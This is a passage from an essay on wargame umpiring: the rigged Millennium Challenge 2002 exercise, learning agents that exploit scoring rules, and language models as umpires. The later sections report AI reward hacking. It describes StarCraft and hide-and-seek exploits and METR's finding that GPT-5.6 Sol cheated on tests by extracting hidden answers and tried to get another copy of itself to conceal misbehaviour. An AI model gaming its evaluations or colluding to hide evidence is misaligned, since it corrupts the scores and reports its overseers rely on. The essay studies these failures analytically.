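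Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge, who both served on red teams connected with the exercise, recall in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the control cell restored the fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. Zenko describes only one refloating, after which Blue applied what it had learned and fought off Red's later attacks. Anderson and Dilegge add that the control cell promised Red that the analysis would record the earlier runs, but that this never happened.

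General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the reset. He argued that if he were killed on the first day, he could sit idle for the next 13, or he could be brought back to provide "13 more days' worth of experiment". *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, a blog post that quotes him, agrees that refloating the fleet was the better choice. That seems right, given how many people had assembled for the exercise. But bringing Blue back adds to the experiment only if Red is still free to surprise it, and Red kept that freedom for about two days.

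### Orders that bypassed the Red commander

The rules already kept Red from attacking at night. On the afternoon of 28 July, the control cell told Red not to move its ships at night either. At 3.40 the next morning it let both sides move, but on land only Blue could start a fight. Van Riper complained that three sets of rules in three days had confused people and sometimes favoured Blue, but he expected the changes to have little effect on the assessment of Blue's concepts.

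Red also asked to have terrorists shoot down one of the civilian airliners that the US military charters to move its forces. The control cell refused, explaining that Blue's deployment schedule was running on a computer with limited memory and that the staff could not stop or change the run. A request the next day to shoot down a tanker aircraft failed too. Blue's planners therefore never had to cope with an interrupted deployment, although Red's strategy was to keep American forces out of the region.

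Van Riper considered the change of 29 July far more serious. The exercise director began bypassing him and sending orders for Red's forces to the officer playing Red's chief of staff. The reason given was that Blue had not yet created the conditions for a landing, so Red's forces had to change to fit the live troops' timetable.

Van Riper's report reproduces two of that day's messages. The first, from 4.10 p.m., lists which of Red's air defences were dead and which had their radars on, then sets out a two-phase plan. For 13 hours the radars would stay on and "absorb" Blue's strikes, although a real commander would have switched some off to hide them. The staff would then spend two hours turning off any surviving defences in the simulation. The message's writer wondered whether this "may be overkill", since Blue needed only a safe corridor.

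At 8.32 p.m. a site called Ajo was still active near the paratroopers' route, and the staff expected to have to turn it off. They were also adjusting troop numbers at the landing sites to give the two sides suitable odds.

Zenko adds that Red had been preparing to shoot down Blue's V-22 Ospreys, transport aircraft with huge propellers that even crude radars could detect. The Marines did not expect to have the Osprey in service for another five years. The control cell forbade Red to fire at Ospreys or C-130 transports, so the exercise did not test whether Red's old radars and missiles could have stopped the Osprey.

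On the same day, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it because it did not fit the personality the organisers had created for Red's commander. The officer now acting as Red's commander asked again on 1 August and was refused, this time on the grounds that Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. Two days later the organisers let Blue's senior mentor, Van Riper's counterpart, decide where Red's chemical weapons were.

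Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him, "You are playing out of character." Van Riper then told his team to follow the chief of staff's orders. Six days into the exercise, he gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

### Scripted successes in August

Up to this point, the organisers could say they were clearing the way for real troops. In August they also scripted events that seemed to show Blue's concepts working.

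On 1 August, Blue's commander, General Bell, praised a plan for special forces to attack a terrorist group and a fishing company that worked with Red. He offered it as evidence for operational net assessment, Blue's database of pooled intelligence. According to Van Riper's report, Blue had got the information directly from special operations staff in the control cell rather than from the database, and the organisers later worked backwards to connect the plan to the database.

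Major General Cash told reporters a similar story in September. In the briefing transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, he described a commander who had to choose between a large conventional attack and an operation against a few key people. Cash said the commander chose the smaller operation because of operational net assessment. The two accounts don't give enough detail to show whether they describe the same operation. If they do, Cash was presenting the control cell's own tip as a success for the concept.

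On 5 August the staff turned to four disputed islands. Blue had calculated that it could not gather enough troops to attack them all with good odds, so the control cell told Red to script a surrender on two. This improved Blue's odds without Blue having to do anything. Suppose that Red had one battalion on each island and Blue had six in total. Before the surrender, Blue would have had a poor ratio for an attacker, six to four. Afterwards it would have had six to two, which meets the common rule of thumb that a successful assault needs three to one.

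Van Riper saw three possible reasons why Blue was so short of troops. The designers might have made Red too strong at the start. Operational net assessment might have failed to help Blue concentrate its forces earlier. Or the simulation might have miscalculated the earlier fighting and left Red with troops it should have lost. Only the second reason would count against Blue's concept, and the scripted surrender made it harder to tell which reason was correct.

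Blue was also hunting Red's leader, the general whom Van Riper had been playing. The staff placed the general in the simulation on 1 August, and for several days Blue's sensors failed to find him. From 5 August the control cell scripted his location every day. On 9 August the general died in a special forces raid that the staff had planned. They had also scripted the intelligence that brought him and a terrorist leader to the same place, where Blue could attack both.

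Blue's failure to find him was a useful result, because the concept depended on knowing more than the enemy. The script replaced that failure with a success. Much the same had happened to Van Riper's 21 buried missiles in the previous year's game, Unified Vision 2001. Zenko writes that Joint Forces Command then told Congress the game had corroborated effects-based operations, the idea of choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions by their expected effect on the enemy.

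### The organisers' defence

Kernan's main defence was that Millennium Challenge was an experiment and Van Riper had treated it as an exercise. In his account, an exercise measures how well forces carry out established methods with existing equipment, while an experiment tests a hypothesis about the future, and its organisers have to make sure that the events they want to study take place. Garamone (2002), in *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, called it an experiment on 18 July, six days before it started, so Kernan had not invented the label to excuse the result.

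On the same day, however, Kernan made his promise of free play, according to an Army Times report quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). In September he said he regretted the phrase, explaining that Red had been free to think but that no exercise or experiment could let it do anything it liked.

The exercise had real deadlines because the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The war in Afghanistan and air patrols over the United States had priority. Kernan explained that if Red had contaminated the landing area with a persistent chemical, a real commander would have waited for the weather to clear it or landed somewhere else. The organisers could do neither, because the aircraft had to go back and the troops could land only in certain training areas. He added that resetting thousands of soldiers is harder than resetting symbols on a screen.

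The blog post that quotes Pace objects that no real soldier would have been exposed to chemicals, and that the staff could have revived simulated casualties just as they had refloated the ships. Reviving them would have answered Kernan's point about the aircraft, because the real troops could have landed for practice while the simulation recorded what sarin would have done to them.

Cash gave the other reason, that chemical weapons made no sense for the character his staff had created. Van Riper replies in his report that he was using the character developed by J-9, the directorate Cash led, and that this character was plainly willing to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded. Neither man quotes the character description, which would show who was right.

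The 36-hour limit explains most of what the control cell did on 29 July, but not the surrender a week later or the death of Red's leader. Kernan defended events like these by saying that the whole scenario had to fit into about 17 days, and that the organisers wanted to see whether Blue's commanders could take in new intelligence, agree on a raid and pass orders down quickly. Events were moving too slowly to produce such a raid, he said, so the staff "had to force the issue". He said they were studying how the Blue commander planned, and "it wasn't so much whether or not he was going to win or lose".

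This is the organisers' best argument. Scripting the position of Red's leader was an acceptable way to time Blue's planning, but it meant that nobody could use the raid as evidence that Blue could find him.

Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, Kernan's deputy, said more directly that "in anything this size, certain things are scripted," because otherwise the organisers could never bring all the parts together. He denied that anyone had manipulated the results, and Pace said he absolutely believed that the game was not rigged.

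### What the exercise could validate

Those denials are hard to judge without knowing what the organisers claimed to have proved. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* opens by saying that the experiment was designed to assess whether a headquarters could carry out Rapid Decisive Operations, the concept for winning quickly with better information. A planning document quoted by Van Riper defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising that concept, and did not mention rejecting it. Cash told reporters that he worked hard to make concepts fail and that some were discarded, but by this definition the experiment could succeed only if the concept survived in some form.

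The same people also had too many jobs. Anderson and Dilegge write that the staff who had developed the concepts oversaw Blue, Red and the control cell, and then analysed the results. They also say that, after smaller trials, independent analysts had recommended scrapping the main concepts, and that the command dismissed those analysts. Nobody else confirms the dismissal. Cash did confirm the overlap, telling reporters that his directorate had developed the concepts and his office had designed the experiment.

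According to Zenko, officials said at press conferences that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts. Trade magazines repeated the claim, and SIGNAL reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" new ways of fighting. But at his 17 September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. Effects-based operations needed more work, and the tools for operational net assessment did not exist yet.

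By elimination, the two concepts that went forward were a standing headquarters and a group that linked the military commander with civilian departments. An exercise with a scripted enemy can test these reasonably well, because both concern how people on Blue's side work together, but it cannot test the two that Kernan held back, which depend on predicting a real opponent. His list was therefore much easier to defend than the claim that everything had passed.

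The evidence for the standing headquarters is better. Its 55 specialists were supposed to save a commander from assembling a staff in a crisis. In June the Army sent the corps that had trained for the exercise to Afghanistan, and the specialists had less than two weeks to prepare a replacement from Fort Hood. Kernan said the specialists did in days what had previously taken weeks or months. This happened before Red's first move, so no script could have affected it.

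The exercise should have been a harder test of how well Blue's soldiers would work with diplomats and other civilian officials. Red planned to confuse Blue about whether its renegade general was acting for his government. Van Riper reports that the control cell restrained this for the first two days because Blue had too few civilian officials to deal with it. Blue also turned down every offer to negotiate.

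Even with the scripting, Blue did not seem to act as quickly as Rapid Decisive Operations required. By Van Riper's count, Blue took 23 days, from 12 July to 3 August, to move in enough forces to begin its offensive. Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting ended.

The final report, which the public could not read until 2010, concedes much of what Van Riper had said. In a passage quoted by Zenko, it says that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. It also says that the changing rules of engagement caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

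This contradicts Kernan, who had told reporters "We did not preconceive anything." But the word "eventually" suggests that the result was fixed during play. Van Riper told Army Times that the organisers "had a predetermined end", which sounds as though they had fixed it beforehand. However, his own report dates the fixed result from "at least 31 July", and Red had been free enough on 27 July to sink the fleet. The documents are consistent with a control cell that started with some unfair rules, lost its fleet, ran into a deadline for the live landing and then never gave Red its freedom back. That is less sinister than fixing the result in advance, but it damaged the test just as much.

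### What happened to the people involved

Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers at Joint Forces Command and heard nothing back. Before the exercise ended, he had also e-mailed several colleagues because he feared the command would issue a press release using his name to support a failed concept, as it had done after Unified Vision. Someone passed the e-mail to Army Times, and the story became public within days. At a briefing on 20 August, Pace insisted that "the money was well spent", as Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported.

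Bell, who had lost the fleet, became one of Van Riper's strongest supporters. He told Zenko that the exercise was "a watershed 'eureka' moment" for red teaming, in which a group thinks and acts like an enemy to find weaknesses in a plan. Bell thought Van Riper had done exactly what he was supposed to do by attacking in a way nobody expected. The Army soon promoted Bell to four-star general. He estimates that he set up at least 20 red teams during his later commands in Europe and Korea.

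Bell was recalling his own career 13 years later, and his account does not show that the 20 teams improved anyone's plans. Still, he traces what he learned to the attack of 27 July rather than to the victories the control cell arranged for him afterwards. The reset did not prevent him from learning, because he knew he had lost.

Many participants were preparing for a real war that summer and had little attention to spare for the exercise. Kernan says he told Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that anyone who wanted to repeat it would have to fund it properly and be willing to cancel it if national priorities changed. Joint Forces Command has since closed, and Anderson and Dilegge say its credibility never recovered.

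### Two readings of the war with Iran

By the 2020s the exercise was famous mainly as a story about Iran, although the scenario never named its enemy. In February 2026, as tension rose, one retelling was titled *How Iran defeated the US in a war*. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and commentators began using the game to explain the war, but they reached opposite conclusions.

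Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026), written about two months into the fighting, presents the game as an accurate warning that the Pentagon ignored. The article compares Van Riper's loose style of command with the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's, whose 31 provincial commands could launch weapons without waiting for orders. By then, Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz to all but four or five ships a day, and its government had survived. Red's government also survived the game, which the article takes to mean that Blue could not achieve all its aims "even with a stacked deck".

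In March, by contrast, retired Army colonel Alexander Bullock argued in *America Lost An Infamous Wargame To Iran. That's Why We're Winning Now* that the 2002 defeat had prepared American forces to win. Bullock worked from 2016 to 2020 at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. He writes that its planners spent two decades looking for answers to Van Riper's attack, and that they kept carriers further from the coast, improved their defences against missiles and small boats, and stopped giving enemies a day's notice in an ultimatum.

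Just Security is right that a cornered enemy may strike first, and it quotes the same warning from the final report. In the game, Van Riper's Red attacked before Blue did and sank a carrier, but in the 2026 war the United States and Israel struck first. Just Security reports that they destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy before it could leave port. Neither article mentions the loss of an American warship.

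Iran's command system does resemble Van Riper's, but Just Security overstates the resemblance by describing Iran's system as his design "adopted wholesale". According to the article, Iran had been developing its methods for nearly four decades, since its war with Iraq, so it began well before 2002. The survival of Red's government is even weaker evidence. The control cell influenced what was left of Red by deciding which troops surrendered, when Red's leader died and when the fighting stopped, so a critic who rejects Blue's victory because of the script cannot treat Red's survival as a finding.

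Bullock gives no example of a decision that Central Command's planners would not have made without the game. He was there for part of the period and may well know that they studied it, but they had many other reasons to prepare for missiles and small boats, including the bombing of the USS Cole and the growth of Iran's arsenal. He also wrote within days of the war's start, and listed the closing of the strait among the attacks that American forces were "decisively" defeating. About two months into the war, Just Security reported that Iran still controlled the strait.

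If Bullock is right, the war cannot confirm or refute the game's result. Planners who move their carriers away from the coast because of a simulated defeat have changed the conditions that produced it, so if the fleet then survives, that doesn't show the simulation was wrong about a fleet near the shore.

The sceptics Bullock mentions point to April 2024, when defenders intercepted 99% of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran fired at Israel. That did not test Van Riper's attack either, because those weapons flew about a thousand kilometres or more and the slower ones took hours. A ship close to Red's coast might have had about a minute to react.

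The war of 2026 also involved a good deal that the game had never tried to represent. Modern War Institute's *The Hidden Systems of Modern War* argues that control of the sea now depends partly on whether shipping companies and insurers believe a route is safe, so an attacker can close a strait by frightening them, without defeating a navy. Millennium Challenge included civilian ships, but no account of it mentions shipowners who could refuse to sail.

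The game cannot serve as a forecast because it doesn't show how often Red's attack would succeed under realistic conditions. The organisers ran it once, the simulation distorted the attack, and after 29 July the control cell chose many of the results itself. More evidence from the war will not settle whether Van Riper exposed a weakness or broke the game. Wargamers still argue about this, as Wargaming Weekly's *Is this the most controversial wargamer ever?* found in March 2026 when it shared an article about him.

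## Learning agents that play against a scoring program

A learning agent is software that improves its play by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a score from the program that runs the game, and becomes more likely to repeat actions followed by high scores. Programmers call this reinforcement learning. In a combat simulation, the scoring program also determines who hit whom, so it does the umpire's job. Unlike a human umpire, or a language model standing in for one, it applies fixed rules and cannot detect that a move is absurd.

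If such an agent took the place of the NAVTAG officer, who worked out that shorter turns meant missiles were coming, it would start by switching its radars on at random. In some games it would happen to do so just after the turns shortened, and its ships would survive more often in those games. Each adjustment would make that timing more likely, until the agent did it in every game. The agent would need only a few lucky games to learn this, whereas the officer had to understand why the turns had shortened. It would not need to know that a rule existed or that anyone would object.

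*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the score instead of solving the intended task. It advises developers to log real measures of success separately from the training score, because the score alone cannot reveal the problem.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many from the scientists involved. In one, Jakob Foerster recalls training agents to command small groups of soldiers in the computer game StarCraft II. The scores rose, and his team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the games, they saw the agents leaving the area where the software let them give orders. Control then passed to the game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good and won the battles for them. The researchers rewrote the boundary so that the built-in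 player could no longer take over. Foerster gives no win rates, but his account shows how an exploit can look like steady progress to anyone who reads only the score.

### Falco against an F-16 pilot

The best-known contest between a learning agent and a military professional took place in August 2020. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the event from the organisers' side. They worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator. Eight teams entered agents. Every fight was between two simulated F-16s, and JSBSim, an open-source flight model, computed their movements.

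The laboratory also trained its own agents for the teams to practise against. The most advanced agent learned by self-play, in which the newest version fought a pool of older versions and met the strongest ones most often. When it won a large enough share of its games, the software added a copy of it to the pool and training continued. This produces a steady supply of well-matched opponents, but they all run in the same simulator, so a flaw in that simulator works against every one of them.

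The winning agent, Falco, came from a small company, Heron Systems. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article about the trials, reports that Heron trained Falco for about five weeks in a league of 102 agents, on at least 4 billion training examples, and that it gained the equivalent of 30 years' flying experience. The article also mentions billions of dogfights, but 30 years is less than a billion seconds, so the two figures cannot both be right. The 4 billion examples were presumably single moments of flight. Since no fight in the trials could last more than five minutes, 30 years of flying would amount to at least three million fights.

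On 20 August Falco fought a pilot with the call sign Banger, an instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls. Falco won all five fights, which started from neutral positions, and won the first four quickly, as the two aircraft met. In the last, Banger drew out the fight by diving towards the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft automatically lost. Heron's earlier agents had broken that limit in almost half of their defensive fights. Heron's lead developer thought Banger was trying to exploit this weakness, but Falco stayed above the limit.

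### What the score rewarded

The simulated aircraft had no guns. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, print the rule that replaced them. Their agent, entered by Lockheed Martin, finished second. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

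(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

This comes to 1 at 500 feet, a half at 1,750 feet, and zero at 3,000 feet. Distance is the only variable, so a shot from straight ahead scored as well as one from behind at the same distance. Ammunition was unlimited, and shells arrived instantly. Pope and colleagues list two ways to lose, taking too much damage and flying too low, but do not mention collisions.

Falco's method suited this rule very well. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it turned towards its enemy at once, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots do not practise this, because their training rules keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid gun shots from nearly head-on. The attack also leaves very little time to aim, since two aircraft closing at a combined 1,200 miles an hour cross the whole scoring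 zone in 1.4 seconds.

In Lockheed's agent, such habits followed directly from the score. An untrained agent could learn almost nothing from the damage rule, because it might never get its opponent into the cone. The team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, a practice called reward shaping. One part of the agent earned points for getting behind its opponent, and it learned to do that. The rewards for two other parts did not depend on which way the opponent was facing, and both learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Another program chose between the three parts ten times a second. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour.

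Lockheed's agent also beat an F-16 weapons instructor 5–0, taking many of its shots from the front and side. Lockheed and Heron had trained their agents separately and both agents attacked head-on, so the tactic probably resulted more from the scoring rule than from an accident in Heron's training.

### Whether the head-on attack was an exploit

The attack broke training rules, but it was not a rules exploit, because those rules exist to keep pilots safe in practice and would not apply in real combat. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, told Aviation Week that both aircraft, including Banger's, "were violating routinely" the distance and angle limits. Banger thought his training had still put him at a disadvantage, because years of keeping to the limits had made him uncomfortable with such passes. He also said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot against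 a real enemy.

The attack would be an exploit if it worked only because of how the simulator handled guns and information. In a real head-on pass, the pilot must aim ahead of a target he sees imperfectly and hit it with a short burst. In the trials, an aircraft only had to keep its nose pointed within one degree of the opponent.

The program also gave each agent its opponent's position, speed, direction and remaining health, with no sensor error. DeMay and colleagues call this perfect information unrealistic. They had tried to make the contest fair by designing the pilot's display to show him the information the agent received. Banger still had to read gauges and move a stick, while Falco received the numbers directly and adjusted its controls about ten times a second.

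Pope and colleagues found that the same agent behaved differently on different types of graphics processor, apparently because of rounding. The rounding differences were around one part in a million, but they grew during a fight and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the later decimal places. A real sensor's errors would be far larger, although an agent trained with such errors might learn to cope with them.

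Javorsek was unsure why Falco had won. He told The Next Web (2020) that the agent could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. The 5–0 score is good evidence that Falco could control a simulated F-16 more precisely than an expert, but much weaker evidence that head-on gun attacks would succeed in war, because the simulator left out most of what makes them difficult.

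### From the simulator to a real aircraft

DARPA's next programme put agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The original plan was to fly small drones first, but I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* reports that the programme skipped that stage and saved at least a year. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said that agents trained in simulation had to fly to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

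Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then the programme's manager, said that the earlier simulations had no rules to stop agents from exceeding the F-16's structural limits, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). An agent could therefore have won with a turn that would damage a real aircraft. That would be a rules exploit, though the article contains no report of Falco or any other agent winning this way. The developers added the limits shortly before the live flights, and an agent could fly the X-62A only after showing that it could routinely fly safely.

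Flight tests started in late 2022. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The X-62A then fought a crewed F-16, and the two passed nose to nose at 1,200 miles an hour, coming within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times the distance of Falco's closest passes. DARPA said the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Falco had ignored such norms because its score didn't depend on them. The later agents followed them after developers wrote limits into the software and screened out agents that flew dangerously.

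The public did not learn from the flights whether the agents kept their advantage over human pilots. Hefron told reporters, including one from Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the results were classified. He also said that asking who had won did not capture the tests' purpose.

The agents' unrealistic knowledge of their opponents took longer to deal with. According to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, experimental aircraft such as the X-62A had typically relied on simulated sensor readings because real ones are incomplete and noisy. In April 2026 an infrared sensor on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an agent, which steered the aircraft into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The company made both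 the sensor and the agent, and its announcement does not compare the results with those from simulated data. Intercepting a jet is also simpler than winning a dogfight against one.

That same month, the Air Force's test pilots tried out improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. By July, the Air Force had also begun piloted flights and autonomy tests with other modified F-16s (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

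### How many exploits the umpires have to catch

Developers cannot always test a tactic in real aircraft, so they may ask people to review the simulated battles and overrule wins that look unrealistic. An invented example shows how thorough the reviewers have to be.

Suppose that an agent can choose between two tactics. The honest one wins 55% of battles, both in the software and in war. The exploit wins 95% in the software but only 20% in war. Without any review, the agent settles on the exploit. Now let umpires turn a share *p* of the exploit's wins into losses. Its recorded win rate falls to 95 × (1 − *p*) per cent, and the agent prefers the honest tactic only when that figure drops below 55. This happens when

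*p* > 1 − 55/95 ≈ 0.42.

Umpires who catch 40% of the false wins therefore don't change the agent's behaviour. The exploit still has a recorded win rate of 57%, so the agent keeps using it and would still lose four out of five battles in war. The umpires may even have made the problem harder to see, because a 57% win rate looks like ordinary competence, while 95% would make most people suspicious.

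Umpires have to catch a larger share of false wins if they mistakenly overrule some honest ones. If they overrule one honest win in ten, the honest tactic's recorded win rate is only 49.5%, and they have to catch about 48% of the false wins.

Deleting suspicious games from the record is much less effective than counting them as losses. Out of 100 battles fought with the exploit, 95 are wins and five are losses. If the umpires delete 80% of the wins, 19 wins and five losses remain, a win rate of 79%. They would have to delete about 94% of the wins before the honest tactic looked better.

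The calculation assumes the exploit is a single tactic that umpires always catch at the same rate, but an agent may find several versions. If umpires catch 80% of the wins from one version and 20% from another, they catch half on average, which is above the threshold. But the agent will switch to the second version, which still has a recorded win rate of 76%.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The playground had no edge, so the hiders first won by picking up a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the boundary walls so that the seekers could not use them, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which the simulator's physics wrongly allowed.

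Reviewers also have to check for exploits throughout training. *SimHack* (2026), a study of language models learning to write code, defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts exploit a loophole. In its experiments, models that exploited more at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner. If the same is true of combat simulations, reviewers who find few exploits in the early games cannot assume that later games will also have few.

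### When resets favour the worse plan

A control cell can also teach an agent the wrong lesson by rescuing it from defeat. Suppose a cautious plan wins 60% of battles and a reckless one wins 40%. The reckless plan tends to lose its aircraft carriers on the first morning, and the control cell often restores them because everyone else still needs a fleet to practise with. The cautious plan's defeats come on the last afternoon, when the control cell has no reason to restore anything.

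If the control cell turns 30 of the reckless plan's 60 defeats in every 100 battles into wins, the plan's recorded win rate rises from 40% to 70%. An agent trained on the record then chooses it over the cautious plan, which wins 60%. Reversing anything more than a third of the defeats is enough to put the reckless plan ahead, even if nobody wants it to win.

If the control cell reverses half of each plan's defeats, the cautious plan records 80% victories and the reckless plan 70%. This order is correct, and it stays correct whenever the cell reverses the same share of both plans' defeats, unless it reverses them all. But the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 10, so an agent needs roughly three times as many battles to tell the plans apart with the same confidence.

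Treating both sides alike is not a complete safeguard. Lockheed's team gave both simulated aircraft ten times their normal health while training the two parts of its agent that specialised in shooting, because many fights had ended almost as soon as the first shot landed, which left the agent little to learn from. The change could have favoured one tactic over another, since a brief pass that would destroy a normal F-16 only damages one with ten times the health.

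Human commanders usually know when they have lost, as Bell did in Millennium Challenge, so misleading records are less likely to fool them. An agent trained on the announced results of that exercise would have learned that Blue lost four minor ships in Red's attack.

### Three scores for one language model

In June 2026 a decision about how to count rule-breaking changed one test result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

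METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task disallowed. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had found in any other public model tested with the same software. The estimate then depended on what METR did with those attempts:

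| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate the model's ability because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the range is so wide.

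METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other tests and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

The model was not training during this test, so the result does not show how it learned to cheat. As in the invented air battles, the scorekeeper must decide how to record a win by an unacceptable method, and each choice produces a different ranking.

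### Where the human precedent fails

Some human players exploit rules in much the same way as learning agents. A soldier in a laser exercise might keep diving behind bushes because his alarm stays silent there. Like an agent, he is repeating whatever scored well. But agents differ from human players in ways that make their exploits more common and harder to correct.

Learning agents play far more than human players do. Thirty years of continuous flying is about 260,000 hours, or 130 times Banger's experience in the F-16. A flaw that shows up once in 100,000 fights would probably never affect a human pilot, but an agent that fights three million times will encounter it about 30 times. Eurisko found the loopholes in Trillion Credit Squadron after only about 10,000 battles. *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's account of the agents it trained for the X-62A, describes simulations that ran around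 the clock and produced millions of dogfights. Testers who spend a few days beforehand trying to break a simulation cannot search nearly as much of it.

An agent like Falco also has no knowledge of unwritten rules. Unlike Salen and Zimmerman's unsportsmanlike player, Falco could not knowingly break the custom of keeping 500 feet away, because it had never come across it. Dharna and colleagues write that an agent "is bound only by what is actually implemented". Designers who want an agent to respect a custom have to write it into the score or the simulator, and they can do this only for the customs they remember to include.

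Language models are different, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing and can usually describe the rules of fair play. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless used methods that its tasks disallowed. OpenAI also told METR about incidents where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is closer to Salen and Zimmerman's cheater, who hides what he does, than to Falco's innocent collision course. METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearly stated rules may help, but they are evidently not enough.

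An agent's reasons are also harder to discover than a human player's. An instructor can ask an officer why he switched his radars on at that moment. Falco could not have explained its actions, and Foerster's team discovered the StarCraft trick only by watching the games. Language models write out some of their reasoning, and METR could read it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on that reasoning's content, since such training could teach the model to hide its intentions.

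Correcting a learning agent also differs from correcting a human pilot. Banger changed his tactics after losing four fights, and most pilots would stop making head-on passes if an instructor told them to. The organisers did not let Falco learn during the trials, and it could not have followed a spoken instruction. Changing its habits would have meant changing the score and retraining it, or adding separate software to block the dangerous move. Developers can then copy the corrected agent into every aircraft they have, but any exploit they haven't discovered will be copied with it. The NAVTAG officer's trick would have spread only if he had told someone.

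## Language models as wargame umpires

A language model works more like the umpire in free Kriegsspiel than like a program with fixed rules. Its training text includes a great deal about infantry attacks, so it can rule that Meckel's charge across the open field would fail and explain why. It can also rule on moves that no designer thought of, such as a bribe or a press conference. But its ruling depends on how it interprets a written order, so the player's wording can affect the result.

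### One turn in Snow Globe

IQT Labs, part of a company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, released free software called Snow Globe in 2024. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) demonstrates it with a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both want the same province.

The software shows each leader the scenario and a record of events so far, then prompts him for a plan. A person can play a leader through a web page, or a language model can play the role. Neither side sees the other's plan. Another model, acting as the control cell, receives both plans with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." Its answer is added to the record, which the leaders use to plan their next moves.

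The language model acting as umpire has no table of losses. The software randomises the model's output, so the same plans can lead to different results. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the words "Include unexpected consequences" made the model introduce events that no leader had ordered, such as riots.

When the rulings were poor, the model had usually repeated itself from one move to the next or made up plans the players had never given. A player could therefore lose because of an order he did not write. Hogan and Brennen do not want to remove this tendency to invent, because an umpire in an open-ended game has to invent plausible events.

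### Military use since 2025

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes a series of Snow Globe games in which people played alongside or against simulated characters. The first took place in April 2025. Teachers at the US Army War College used AI to help write detailed responses to students' moves, according to a 2026 article in the college's online journal, War Room. The War Room article links the game to free Kriegsspiel and reports that the teachers thought it was a success.

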